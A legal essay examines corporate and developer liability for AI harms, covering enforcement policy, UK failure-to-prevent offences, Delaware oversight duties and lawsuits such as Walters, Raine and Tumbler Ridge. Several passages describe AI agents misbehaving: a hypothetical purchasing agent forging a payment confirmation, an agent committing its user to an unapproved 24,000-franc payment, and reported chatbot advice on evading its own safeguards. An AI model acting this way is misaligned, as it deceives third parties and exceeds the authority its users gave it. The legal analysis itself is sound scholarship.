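Prosecutors offer the largest rewards to companies that come forward. In March 2026 the Justice Department adopted its first department-wide corporate enforcement policy. Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* explains that prosecutors will decline the case if a company voluntarily discloses its misconduct, meets certain requirements and has no serious aggravating circumstances. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* adds that companies that fall just short can still get 50 to 75 percent off the low end of the sentencing guidelines' fine range and avoid an outside monitor. The purchasing firm can use this policy only if it catches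 the forgery before the authorities do, so monitoring is probably the most valuable part of its programme.

These rewards don't fully answer Luskin. They depend on the prosecutor's discretion, and a company can't ask a court to acquit it on the ground that it took enough care.

### British law: a defence the company must prove

British prosecutors traditionally had the opposite problem, because for most serious crimes they had to find a "directing mind", usually a director or someone close to the top, who was personally guilty. This was very hard in large companies, where directors seldom deal with the details. Parliament responded by creating offences of failing to prevent bribery in 2010, the facilitation of tax evasion in 2017, and fraud in 2023.

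The fraud offence, in section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, applies to organisations that meet at least two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million and more than 250 employees. The organisation is guilty if an associated person commits fraud intending to benefit it or a client whom that person serves on its behalf. Associated persons include employees, agents, subsidiaries and anyone else who performs services for the organisation. Whether an AI agent could be one is a separate question. The penalty is a fine, which is unlimited in the more serious cases.

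The prosecution does not have to prove that a director knew of the fraud, or even that the company was careless. The company has a defence if it shows, on the balance of probabilities (the civil standard), that it had reasonable procedures or that it was not reasonable to expect any. The tax offences have a similar defence, while the Bribery Act requires "adequate" procedures.

Government guidance on the fraud offence has six principles: proportionate procedures, commitment from the top, risk assessment, due diligence, communication and training, and monitoring and review. As Solicitors Journal's *Failure to prevent fraud* points out, the guidance states expressly that following these principles does not guarantee a defence, because each organisation must fit its procedures to its own risks. The purchasing firm might therefore need a specific check on payment confirmations, and a general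 course on honesty would probably not be enough.

Only one jury is known to have ruled on the bribery defence. The managing director of Skansen Interiors, a London refurbishment company with about 30 staff, paid bribes to win office contracts. A new chief executive discovered the payments and reported them to the police. The company argued that a small firm in an open-plan office did not need elaborate procedures, and that its financial controls and general policies on honesty were enough. The jury convicted it in 2018. By then the company was dormant and had no money, so the judge imposed no penalty. Critics reasonably asked what the prosecution had achieved, since the company had also reported itself.

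The most detailed recent case involves Ultra Electronics, a British defence and aerospace supplier whose agents sought airport and government contracts in Oman and Algeria. In May 2026 a judge approved a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend the case while the company meets certain conditions. The Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures £10m from British defence supplier* reports a £10 million penalty and another £4.8 million for the cost of the investigation.

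Ultra did have anti-bribery policies, so the case gives some idea of what "adequate" means. According to HSF Kramer's *Ultra Electronics DPA*, the company had no formal process for assessing bribery risk, and its policies on joint ventures were generic. Employees easily bypassed or ignored the required forms and approvals. Errors in the procedures led Ultra to classify some countries as low risk, so its agents in Algeria escaped more extensive checks. Ultra's compliance efforts did not reduce its culpability for sentencing purposes either. It did help that a new owner replaced the management and overhauled compliance. Ultra got a 45 percent discount for reporting itself and cooperating, even though it had waited four years to disclose the conduct in Oman. HSF Kramer notes that some may see this as a mixed message.

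Across the three types of offence, the record is thin:

| Failure to prevent | In force since | Known results |
|---|---|---|
| Bribery | July 2011 | Guilty pleas by Sweett Group (2015), Petrofac (2021) and Glencore (2022); Skansen's jury conviction; deferred prosecutions of companies including Rolls-Royce, Airbus and Ultra |
| Facilitation of tax evasion | September 2017 | One company charged; 13 investigations under way in July 2026 |
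| Fraud | September 2025 | No publicised case by the end of August 2026 |

Warlow's *SFO Announces Deferred Prosecution Agreement With Ultra Electronics* (2026) counts Ultra's as the Serious Fraud Office's 13th deferred prosecution agreement, while HSF Kramer counts 14. The Crown Prosecution Service's 2023 agreement with the gambling company Entain may explain the difference. Most of these agreements concern bribery, but a few concern fraud by the company itself. Spotlight on Corruption's *SFO secures £15 million bribery settlement with UK defence company Ultra Electronics* (2026) calls the Ultra agreement the office's first successful corporate bribery case since Glencore's £276 million penalty in 2022.

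Mayer Brown's *Eye on economic crime* (2025) identified the company facing the tax charge as Bennett Verby, an accountancy firm in Stockport. Prosecutors charged it in August 2025, almost eight years after the offence came into force, over alleged fraud in claims for research tax credits. Ross Martin's *Corporate Criminal Offences six monthly update* gives September 2027 as the trial date. By the end of 2025 the tax authority had reviewed and rejected 126 possible cases. White (2026), in *HMRC Investigating 13 Cos. For Failure To Prevent Tax Fraud*, reported the rise to 13 investigations. The authority says the law's main purpose is to change behaviour, so the number of investigations is not the only measure of success. That may well be right, but it makes success hard to check, because nobody can count the frauds that better procedures prevented.

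A second jury may soon consider what counts as adequate procedures. The Serious Fraud Office has charged United Insurance Brokers with failing to prevent US-based intermediaries from bribing officials in Ecuador to win reinsurance contracts worth $38 million. Clifford Chance's *Prosecution for failure to prevent bribery may bring further clarity* (2025) puts the alleged bribes at about $3 million. Coyle's *United Insurance Brokers faces June 2027 trial over Ecuadorian bribery claims* (2025) reports that the court set the trial for June 2027. Until then, companies mostly have to learn the standard from settlements, in which the company has strong reason to accept the prosecutor's view of its procedures.

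Parliament has made the procedures defence less important in some cases. Since 29 June 2026, prosecutors have been able to attribute any crime by a company's senior managers to the company. Clifford Chance's *Failure to prevent fraud* (2026) predicts that this will often be the easier way to get a conviction, since prosecutors need not show that the crime was meant to benefit the company. A company prosecuted this way also has no procedures defence. If the purchasing firm's finance director forged the confirmation, the firm's position would be close to that of an American company, but it could still rely on its programme if a junior clerk did it.

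### Food and drug law: the powerless officer

The responsible corporate officer doctrine makes individuals liable, often without proof that they knew of the violation. It began with the prosecution of Joseph Dotterweich, who ran a company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers, repackaged them and shipped them under its own label. Two shipments broke the federal food and drug law because the drugs were mislabelled or below standard. The jury convicted Dotterweich but not his company. In United States v. Dotterweich (1943) the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. It reasoned that consumers of food and drugs cannot protect themselves, so Congress could place the risk on people who were otherwise innocent but stood in a responsible relation to the danger.

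United States v. Park (1975) set out what prosecutors must prove. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971. The Food and Drug Administration wrote to Park about Baltimore, and his staff told him, when he asked, that a divisional vice president was dealing with it. Inspectors returned in 1972 and found improved conditions but still saw signs of rodents. Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and lost, and the judge fined him $250.

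The Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction. Prosecutors had to show that a violation occurred, that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. They did not have to show that he meant any harm. Delegating the work to people he trusted was not enough, particularly since he had already learned from Philadelphia that the system was not working.

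The Court left officers one defence, because the law does not require what is "objectively impossible". An officer can bring evidence that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation, and the prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he was not. This rule is harder on company officers than the war crimes rule is on commanders, because a war crimes prosecutor must also prove that the commander knew or should have known of the crimes.

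Judges disagree on whether the doctrine requires negligence. Austin and Peter DeCoster, father and son, ran an Iowa egg company whose eggs caused a large salmonella outbreak in 2010. Both pleaded guilty as responsible officers without admitting that they knew the eggs were contaminated, and a judge sentenced each of them to three months in prison. An appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016, but its three judges wrote separately. One said the DeCosters' liability was not vicarious because they were being punished for their own failure to prevent the outbreak. Another read Park as requiring negligence and upheld the sentences because he thought the DeCosters had been negligent. The third would have required a guilty state of mind for any prison sentence.

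The doctrine does not cover most crimes. Courts apply it to laws that protect public health and safety and require no mental element, so the purchasing firm's president would not be guilty of the clerk's fraud. But a legislature could write an AI safety law of the same type. The head of a company that released an unsafe model would then have to show that the defect was beyond his power to prevent or correct, which would be difficult if he could have delayed the release.

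### Delaware: the duty to watch

Delaware's rules concern what directors owe their own company. When a company pays for wrongdoing that its board failed to notice, shareholders can sue the directors on the company's behalf. Any damages go to the company, so the clerk's supplier would get nothing.

The duty comes from a 1996 decision about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors who referred patients. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings them information about compliance. He called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed the test in Stone v. Ritter (2006). Directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor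 it. Either way, shareholders must show bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness is not enough, and most Delaware companies' charters protect directors from paying damages for it.

Two later cases made the duty somewhat stricter for a company's most important risks. One involved Blue Bell, which made little besides ice cream and whose products caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. Its managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no committee or regular process for discussing food safety. In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholders' suit go ahead. It held that a board must make a good-faith effort to monitor "mission critical" risks, and that managers' compliance with food safety rules was not enough if no system brought the issue to the board.

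A lower court applied Marchand to Boeing in 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The plaintiffs alleged that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not regularly discuss safety, and treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The judge allowed the main claim against the directors to proceed. They settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to Boeing.

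Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, asks what this duty means for boards whose companies build or use AI. No Delaware court has yet applied the duty to AI. Petrin expects Marchand to make claims easier where AI is central to the business or especially risky, which would cover any company that mainly sells AI models. He would have managers evaluate a system's reliability, safeguards and effects on other people before release, then monitor it for technical errors, discrimination, invasions of privacy, and physical, mental or economic harm.

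Petrin suggests that boards can learn from lawsuits which harms to look for. A US jury recently found Meta and YouTube liable over addictive design that harmed a user, and the Harvard law professor John Coates asked what their boards would do with that fact. Delaware law does not let directors ignore "red flags", meaning warning signs that a careful observer would see. Petrin argues that once other companies have lost cases over one kind of harm, a board will find it hard to defend doing nothing about similar harm from its own products. He accepts that new kinds of harm are different, because directors have had no warning to ignore. AI may also make warnings harder to spot, and he cites work by Pierluigi Matera on how opaque systems can conceal problems until they have caused damage.

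Directors may use AI to keep up with all this information, within limits. Petrin discusses a 2026 Australian case, Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier, in which the court saw nothing wrong with AI helping directors navigate their board papers. But it warned against substituting AI summaries for careful reading, and said that judgement remains the directors' job.

The duty may still be weaker than Petrin's account suggests. SolarWinds sold network software that hackers compromised in 2020, exposing thousands of its customers. Its shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for about two years, although it was a central risk for the company. A Delaware judge dismissed the case in 2022 because the board had delegated cybersecurity to committees, and poor oversight did not amount to bad faith. He also stressed that the company had not broken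 any law on cybersecurity, whereas Blue Bell and Boeing operated under detailed safety regulation. An AI company's directors could make both arguments if they had a safety committee, even an ineffective one, and no statute governed the harm. New safety legislation would therefore make such suits easier to bring, even if it gave shareholders no new rights.

### From output to failure

Applied to the clerk's forgery, the four rules give these results:

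| Rule | Careful firm, forgery | Careless firm, forgery | Careless firm, no forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| US respondeat superior | Firm guilty, perhaps with a lower fine | Firm guilty | Not guilty |
| Responsible officer (if a statute covered forgery) | Officer guilty unless powerless | Officer guilty | Not guilty |
| UK failure to prevent fraud (large firm) | Not guilty if it proves reasonable procedures | Firm guilty | Not guilty |
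| Delaware oversight | Directors not liable | Directors liable only for bad faith | No claim |

Respondeat superior is the closest to liability for the output, because the clerk's crime is enough to make the firm guilty and the firm's care affects only the punishment. Next is the responsible officer doctrine, which formally punishes the officer's own failure but gives little credit for trying to an officer who has the power to prevent a violation. The British offences are roughly in the middle, because the clerk's crime triggers liability but the firm's own care can remove it. Delaware's duty covers only failure to prevent. It is more lenient than negligence because a breach requires bad faith, and a board can be quite careless without acting in bad faith.

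None of the four creates a standing duty, so a careless firm is not liable if its clerk is honest. A deferred prosecution agreement comes closest to creating one. Under its agreement, Ultra must report to the Serious Fraud Office every year for three years on how well its compliance programme works, whether or not anyone pays another bribe.

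## How are courts deciding civil claims over AI harms?

Very few courts have reached a final decision on whether an AI company must pay for harm its model caused. The best-known American cases have settled or are still at an early stage, so most of what the public knows about them is allegation. The results differ largely because the claimants had to prove different things. In Germany, claimants have won by showing what a model wrote. In the US state of Georgia, a man sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, after the chatbot falsely linked him to a crime. He lost, partly because he could not show that OpenAI had been careless.

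| Case | Harm at issue | What the claimant mainly has to prove | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies (Florida) | Suicide of a 14-year-old | A defective product, or carelessness | Settled, January 2026 |
| Campact v. xAI (Hamburg) | False claim about a campaign group | That the company's chatbot published it | Interim injunction, September 2025 |
| GEMA v. OpenAI (Munich) | Copied song lyrics | That the model reproduced them | OpenAI lost at first instance, November 2025 |
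| Walters v. OpenAI (Georgia) | False report of embezzlement | Fault in publishing a damaging statement | OpenAI won, May 2025 |
| Raine v. OpenAI (California) | Suicide of a 16-year-old | A defective product, or carelessness | No reported ruling on liability |
| Tumbler Ridge suits (California) | Eight people shot dead | A duty to act, and carelessness | OpenAI's motion to dismiss pending |
| Florida State University suit (Florida) | Fatal campus shooting | A duty to act, and carelessness | No reported ruling on OpenAI's motion to dismiss |

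### Claims tied to the output

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. One of her claims was that the app was a defective product. American product liability law can make a seller pay for a defect without proof of carelessness, but courts developed it for physical goods and have generally refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product. (New EU rules expressly cover software.)

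In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit go ahead. She accepted that the app could be a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as speech protected by the First Amendment. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so Conway did not decide whether the app was defective or whether it caused Setzer's death. In January 2026 Garcia and several other families agreed to settle with Character Technologies and Google on undisclosed terms, so no jury will decide those questions.

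A claim like Garcia's is somewhat narrower than liability for the output, because a harmful conversation is not automatically a defect. The suit over Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old Texan who killed himself in 2025, relies on both of the usual tests for a design defect. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), his family allege that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. They also allege that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits when safer alternatives were feasible, such as a model that actually refuses to continue a conversation about self-harm. The consumer test is close to liability for the output, since the transcript may be most of the evidence. The risk-benefit test is closer to negligence because it involves comparing the product with what the company could have built. In California, though, once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury,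 the company must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

German courts have gone further in treating a model's words as the company's own. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction against xAI after its chatbot, Grok, wrote on the social network X that taxpayers funded the campaign group Campact. The court attributed the statement to xAI, whose account had published it. Two months later the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, which manages music rights, over nine German songs whose lyrics ChatGPT could reproduce. The court rejected OpenAI's argument that users were responsible for whatever their prompts produced, because OpenAI had chosen the training data and built the model, and very simple prompts produced the lyrics.

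German law allows an injunction against an unlawful statement or copy without proof of fault, which helped these claimants. Damages normally require at least negligence. The two rulings therefore make it hard for a company to deny responsibility for what its model writes, but they don't require a careful company to compensate everyone the output harms.

Even under a negligence rule, a court may find a defendant liable on little more evidence than the AI's output. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, although it heard almost nothing about how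 Air Canada had built or tested the system. The damages were only about C$650, which may be why nobody argued the question of reasonable care at length.

### Claims tied to the company's conduct

Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a gun-rights group had accused him of embezzling its money. If harmful output were enough for liability, Walters would have had at least the start of a good case, but American defamation law also requires the publisher to be at fault.

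In May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes and soon worked out that the story was false, so the judge thought a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact. Walters admitted that he had suffered no damage. He also could not identify any precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken and OpenAI had not. He argued instead that releasing a system known to invent facts is careless, but the judge said that accepting this would amount to strict liability. The ruling is the clearest example so far of a court crediting an AI developer for its care, although a claimant who had lost a job because an employer believed the story would have had a much stronger case.

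Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months. His parents allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing for its GPT-4o model into about a week to release it before a rival Google product. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm and that nobody stepped in. They later claimed that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its rules for conversations about suicide. OpenAI denies that it caused his death, and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he broke the terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

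In late 2026, families with claims like the Raines' were still trying to establish in San Francisco whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*). The claimants' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate but coordinated suits that eight other state attorneys general announced on 14 October.

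Claims tied to conduct also depend on which danger the company knew about. A mentally ill man killed his mother and himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, and a federal lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's design fed his delusions. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the case because of a similar one in state court. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused. According to the Daily Journal, he reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others. A company could know that its chatbot might worsen suicidal thoughts without knowing that it might encourage a user to kill someone else.

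### The Tumbler Ridge suits

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students, an educational assistant and herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar from ChatGPT eight months earlier. According to a letter from OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) to Canada's AI minister, an automated system detected her account in June 2025, and staff then reviewed it to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but did not report it, because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold. She opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return,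 but it says it discovered this account only after her name became public.

The claimants, however, say that two employees who reviewed the account thought its user posed a credible threat of serious harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The newer complaints allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the recommendation (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision and denied that public relations played any part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police. No court has made a finding on these allegations.

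The families of seven victims sued in April 2026. Another 30 people who were present at the shooting, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on 2 September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had left mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province filed its own suit later that month, and the local school district has also sued. By November there were 41 suits.

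OpenAI first tried to move the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting to Canada. It argued that the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools, which British Columbia's courts are best placed to assess (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The individual claimants replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. They also fear that British Columbia's wrongful-death rules would leave some families with very little.

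#### A duty to warn

The claimants' main theory is that OpenAI wronged them by not contacting the police. Common law courts are usually reluctant to impose liability for a failure to act, and even more so when the harm is another person's crime, so the claimants need an exception.

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976). In that case, a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and killed her two months later. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, which may mean warning the victim or the police. An article in Lawfare treats whether this principle extends to AI companies as largely unresolved. Stacey argues that the principle should apply because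 ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar.

On 18 November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all the suits. In response to the Tarasoff argument, it said that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law. It could also argue that the duty is narrow even for therapists, because a California statute now limits their liability to cases in which the patient seriously threatened a reasonably identifiable victim. The state's Supreme Court applied a similar limit in Thompson v. County of Alameda (1980). A county had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The court found no duty to warn because the threat did not point to any particular child. That case is a serious obstacle for the plaintiffs unless Van Rootselaar's chats named the school or the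 people in it.

The claimants probably have a stronger argument if they rely on OpenAI's position rather than on therapy. OpenAI supplied the tool, could read the conversations, had chosen to monitor them for violence, and employed staff to decide when to call the police. A duty limited to cases that a company's own reviewers have judged credible would be far narrower than a duty to watch everyone. It would still extend existing law, and OpenAI can reasonably object on policy grounds that a company afraid of liability would report large numbers of harmless users to the police, because hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT and many of them write about violence with no intention of committing any.

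O'Leary's letter may help the claimants on breach. It says OpenAI would report the same account under its current rules, which no longer require a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. American courts generally don't allow safety improvements made after an injury as proof of earlier negligence. But the letter dates some of the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", which could be before the shooting. If so, a jury might ask why OpenAI didn't review accounts it had already banned.

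Another case in California involves an identifiable victim, which the Tumbler Ridge claims may lack. A woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who stalked her. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports her claim that OpenAI had once deactivated his account over "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, yet failed to warn anyone named in his chat logs or to suspend his access. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes further claims that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to put engagement ahead of safety. If the law imposes a duty to warn, that duty seems easier to establish in her case.

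#### The free speech defence and the chat logs

OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. The families who sued in April accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooting, and the defence fits that claim better because it concerns what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar. The defence is a weak answer to the claim that OpenAI failed to warn the police, because a failure to call them is not speech by a chatbot.

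The cases increasingly concern ChatGPT's output as well as OpenAI's alleged failure to act. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that the shooter's chat logs be released on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives. She called ChatGPT's responses to a user who had identified herself as a troubled minor "a central issue in these cases", according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The article also describes reports in the magazine Mother Jones that the chatbot advised Van Rootselaar on improving an ammunition device and getting around its own safeguards. Corley's order concerns public access and does not decide whether those reports are accurate or whether OpenAI is liable.

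OpenAI's defence is factually simpler in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, whose gunman had allegedly consulted ChatGPT. In September 2026 the company asked a federal court to dismiss the case. It argued that it had no way to know the gunman's plans and no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the claimant, whose husband died, replied in October that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI cannot say that none of its staff had read the conversations. This difference could have the awkward result that a company that reviews its users' chats faces more liability than one that never does.

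### Where negligence law falls short

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the most thorough defence of negligence as the main rule for AI. He notes that most scholars of AI liability have preferred other rules. He thinks negligence suits foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, because it is flexible enough to cover the very different things they do. Product liability has gaps that matter more for AI than for most goods. It fits poorly when a developer uses a model internally, stores its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) insecurely, or gives them away. But he wants courts to change negligence law in two ways.

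American courts are wary of negligence claims for purely emotional harm, as they are for purely financial losses like the supplier's $1 million, because such losses can spread almost without limit. This leaves a large gap in how negligence law covers AI harms. The Tumbler Ridge claimants include witnesses to the shooting, some of whom may have no physical injury, as well as a province and a school district, whose own losses are presumably financial.

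A human clerk who forged the confirmation could not rely on this limit, since the law of fraud exists largely to compensate people for lost money. But fraud requires an intention to deceive, and the developer had none. Ramakrishnan proposes extending the developer's duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model's behavior is closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. The supplier would still have to prove that the developer was careless. The extension would not cover every disappointing chatbot answer, so it avoids most of the problem of unlimited claims.

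Ramakrishnan's other change would make it easier to prove carelessness, which Walters failed to show and which is hard to prove from outside the company. He proposes adapting the malfunction doctrine from product liability to negligence. Under that doctrine, if a new car's brakes fail on its first trip, a jury may infer a defect even though nobody can identify the faulty part. Similarly, if a model does something closely analogous to an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly falls short of legitimate expectations of safety, the claimant could put the case to a jury without further evidence of breach.

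Under this rule, the forged confirmation would be enough to get the supplier a trial. The developer could respond with its test results and monitoring records, and the jury could still find the developer careful. The proposal is milder than the reversed burden in Britain's failure-to-prevent offences because the claimant would still have to persuade the jury, but in practice it would put considerable pressure on a developer to produce its records.

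The proposal's weakness is that AI models are not much like brakes. Carmakers know how to make brakes that almost never fail, so a failure suggests carelessness. Nobody yet knows how to build a capable model that never deceives anyone, so a model's misbehaviour is weaker evidence of carelessness. The judge in Walters made essentially this point. A jury that sees a forged document and a ruined supplier may not appreciate the difference. Restricting the doctrine to egregious conduct helps, because developers are more likely to have ways of preventing forgery and hacking than ordinary factual errors. If that assumption is wrong, the doctrine would work much like strict liability.

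### Treating the model as an employee

Some legal scholars would use vicarious liability to avoid the problem of proving carelessness. Anat Lior of Drexel argues in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) that the law should treat an AI system as a legal agent, and the person or company behind it as a principal that is strictly liable for its wrongs. Mihailis Diamantis of the University of Iowa argues in *Vicarious Liability for AI* that if a company replaces its employees with software and vicarious liability no longer applies, automation has reduced its liability without making anyone safer. Diamantis would look at whether the company controls the system and benefits from it, the usual reasons for making employers liable.

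This argument is attractive in the purchasing case. A manufacturer whose clerk forged a payment confirmation would very likely have to compensate the supplier, and it is hard to see why the supplier should be worse off because the manufacturer used an AI. But the analogy also suggests that the manufacturer is liable, since the agent was buying parts on its behalf, and in the example the manufacturer is bankrupt. To sue the developer instead, the supplier would have to argue that the developer was also the agent's employer, perhaps like a staffing agency that has lent out a worker. Courts usually look for the business with the right to control the work, which may well be the manufacturer.

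Another question is whether the agent was acting within the scope of its job. Employers are liable when an employee strays a little from the task (a "detour") but not when the employee goes off on an errand of his own (a "frolic"). *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) applies this distinction to AI agents that drift from their instructions. In one example, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. He had authorised it to negotiate for access but had never approved a large payment. Yao would use the interaction log to find where an agent departed from what its user had approved.

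If courts applied the frolic rule strictly, vicarious liability would disappear when a model pursued goals that nobody gave it. The same gap appears in command responsibility when a weapon goes "rogue". American tort law offers a way around this gap. In Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his ship opened the valves of its dry dock, and the ship partly sank. The appeals court held the government liable even though the sailor was plainly not doing his job, because damage by crew members coming and going was a characteristic risk of keeping a ship there. By that reasoning, forgery by an AI purchasing agent is a characteristic risk of letting software buy things without supervision.

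Ramakrishnan raises another objection, which he calls the "baseline problem". Courts judge a human employee against a reasonable person, but no comparison is obviously right for an AI. A model may read a 300-page contract faster and more accurately than any lawyer, then make a mistake that a child would notice. It was negligent by the standard of a careful human, but may have been excellent for a model of its generation. If courts compared it with the best available model, most of the industry would become negligent whenever a rival released something better. The baseline matters much less for forgery or theft, which are wrong however competent the wrongdoer is. Vicarious liability is therefore easiest to defend for conduct that would be a deliberate wrong if a person did it. Ramakrishnan would also help claimants in those cases through negligence law.

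### Linking a missing test to the injury

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor who favours strict liability, considers the need to prove causation a basic weakness of negligence for advanced AI. He argues in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that claimants have to identify a specific precaution that the developer should have taken and that would have prevented the injury. There may be no such precaution, because nobody yet has a reliable method of making advanced systems safe. A developer that skipped its tests could argue that the tests would have found nothing, or that it would not have known how to fix what they found.

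In the Raine case, even if OpenAI did cut months of testing to a week, the family still need evidence that the missing weeks would have revealed how GPT-4o behaves over months of conversation with a suicidal teenager. OpenAI could reply that pre-release tests mostly use short conversations. The 377 flagged messages may help the family more than the rushed testing, because they would show that the company's systems detected the danger while there was still time to act.

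The reply to Weil is that courts have long relaxed the proof of causation they require when the defendant's own lapse created the uncertainty. In Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a California motel pool. State law required either a lifeguard or a sign warning that there was none, and the motel had neither. Nobody saw the drowning, so nobody could prove that a lifeguard would have saved them. The California Supreme Court pointed out that a lifeguard would also have been a witness, and required the motel to prove that its violation had not caused the deaths. A developer that ran no tests has similarly deprived plaintiffs of the best evidence of what the tests would have shown.

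Lior, whom Yao cites, argues that a developer can foresee that alignment failures as a class will happen, even if it may not be able to predict a particular one, and that courts could treat this as enough for foreseeability. Yao agrees that this helps establish a duty of care, but objects that it does not determine how to divide fault between the developer and a user whose instructions also contributed.

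These replies answer much of Weil's objection when the developer skipped a standard test or kept no records. They help a claimant less against a developer that ran every known test and released a model it could not fully explain. The claimant would then have to argue that releasing the model at all was negligent. Courts can accept that argument in principle, but the Walters ruling suggests they are wary of it.

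Causation is difficult to prove for a different reason in the Tumbler Ridge case. OpenAI made no report to the police, and the effect of a report would have depended on what the police did with it over the next eight months. They might have visited the house, looked for guns, or filed the report and done nothing. OpenAI has argued that the case depends on local policing and firearms regulation. It made that argument about where to hold the trial, but it could also use it to contest causation if the claims reach a jury.

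## Could a company be convicted for what its AI agents did?

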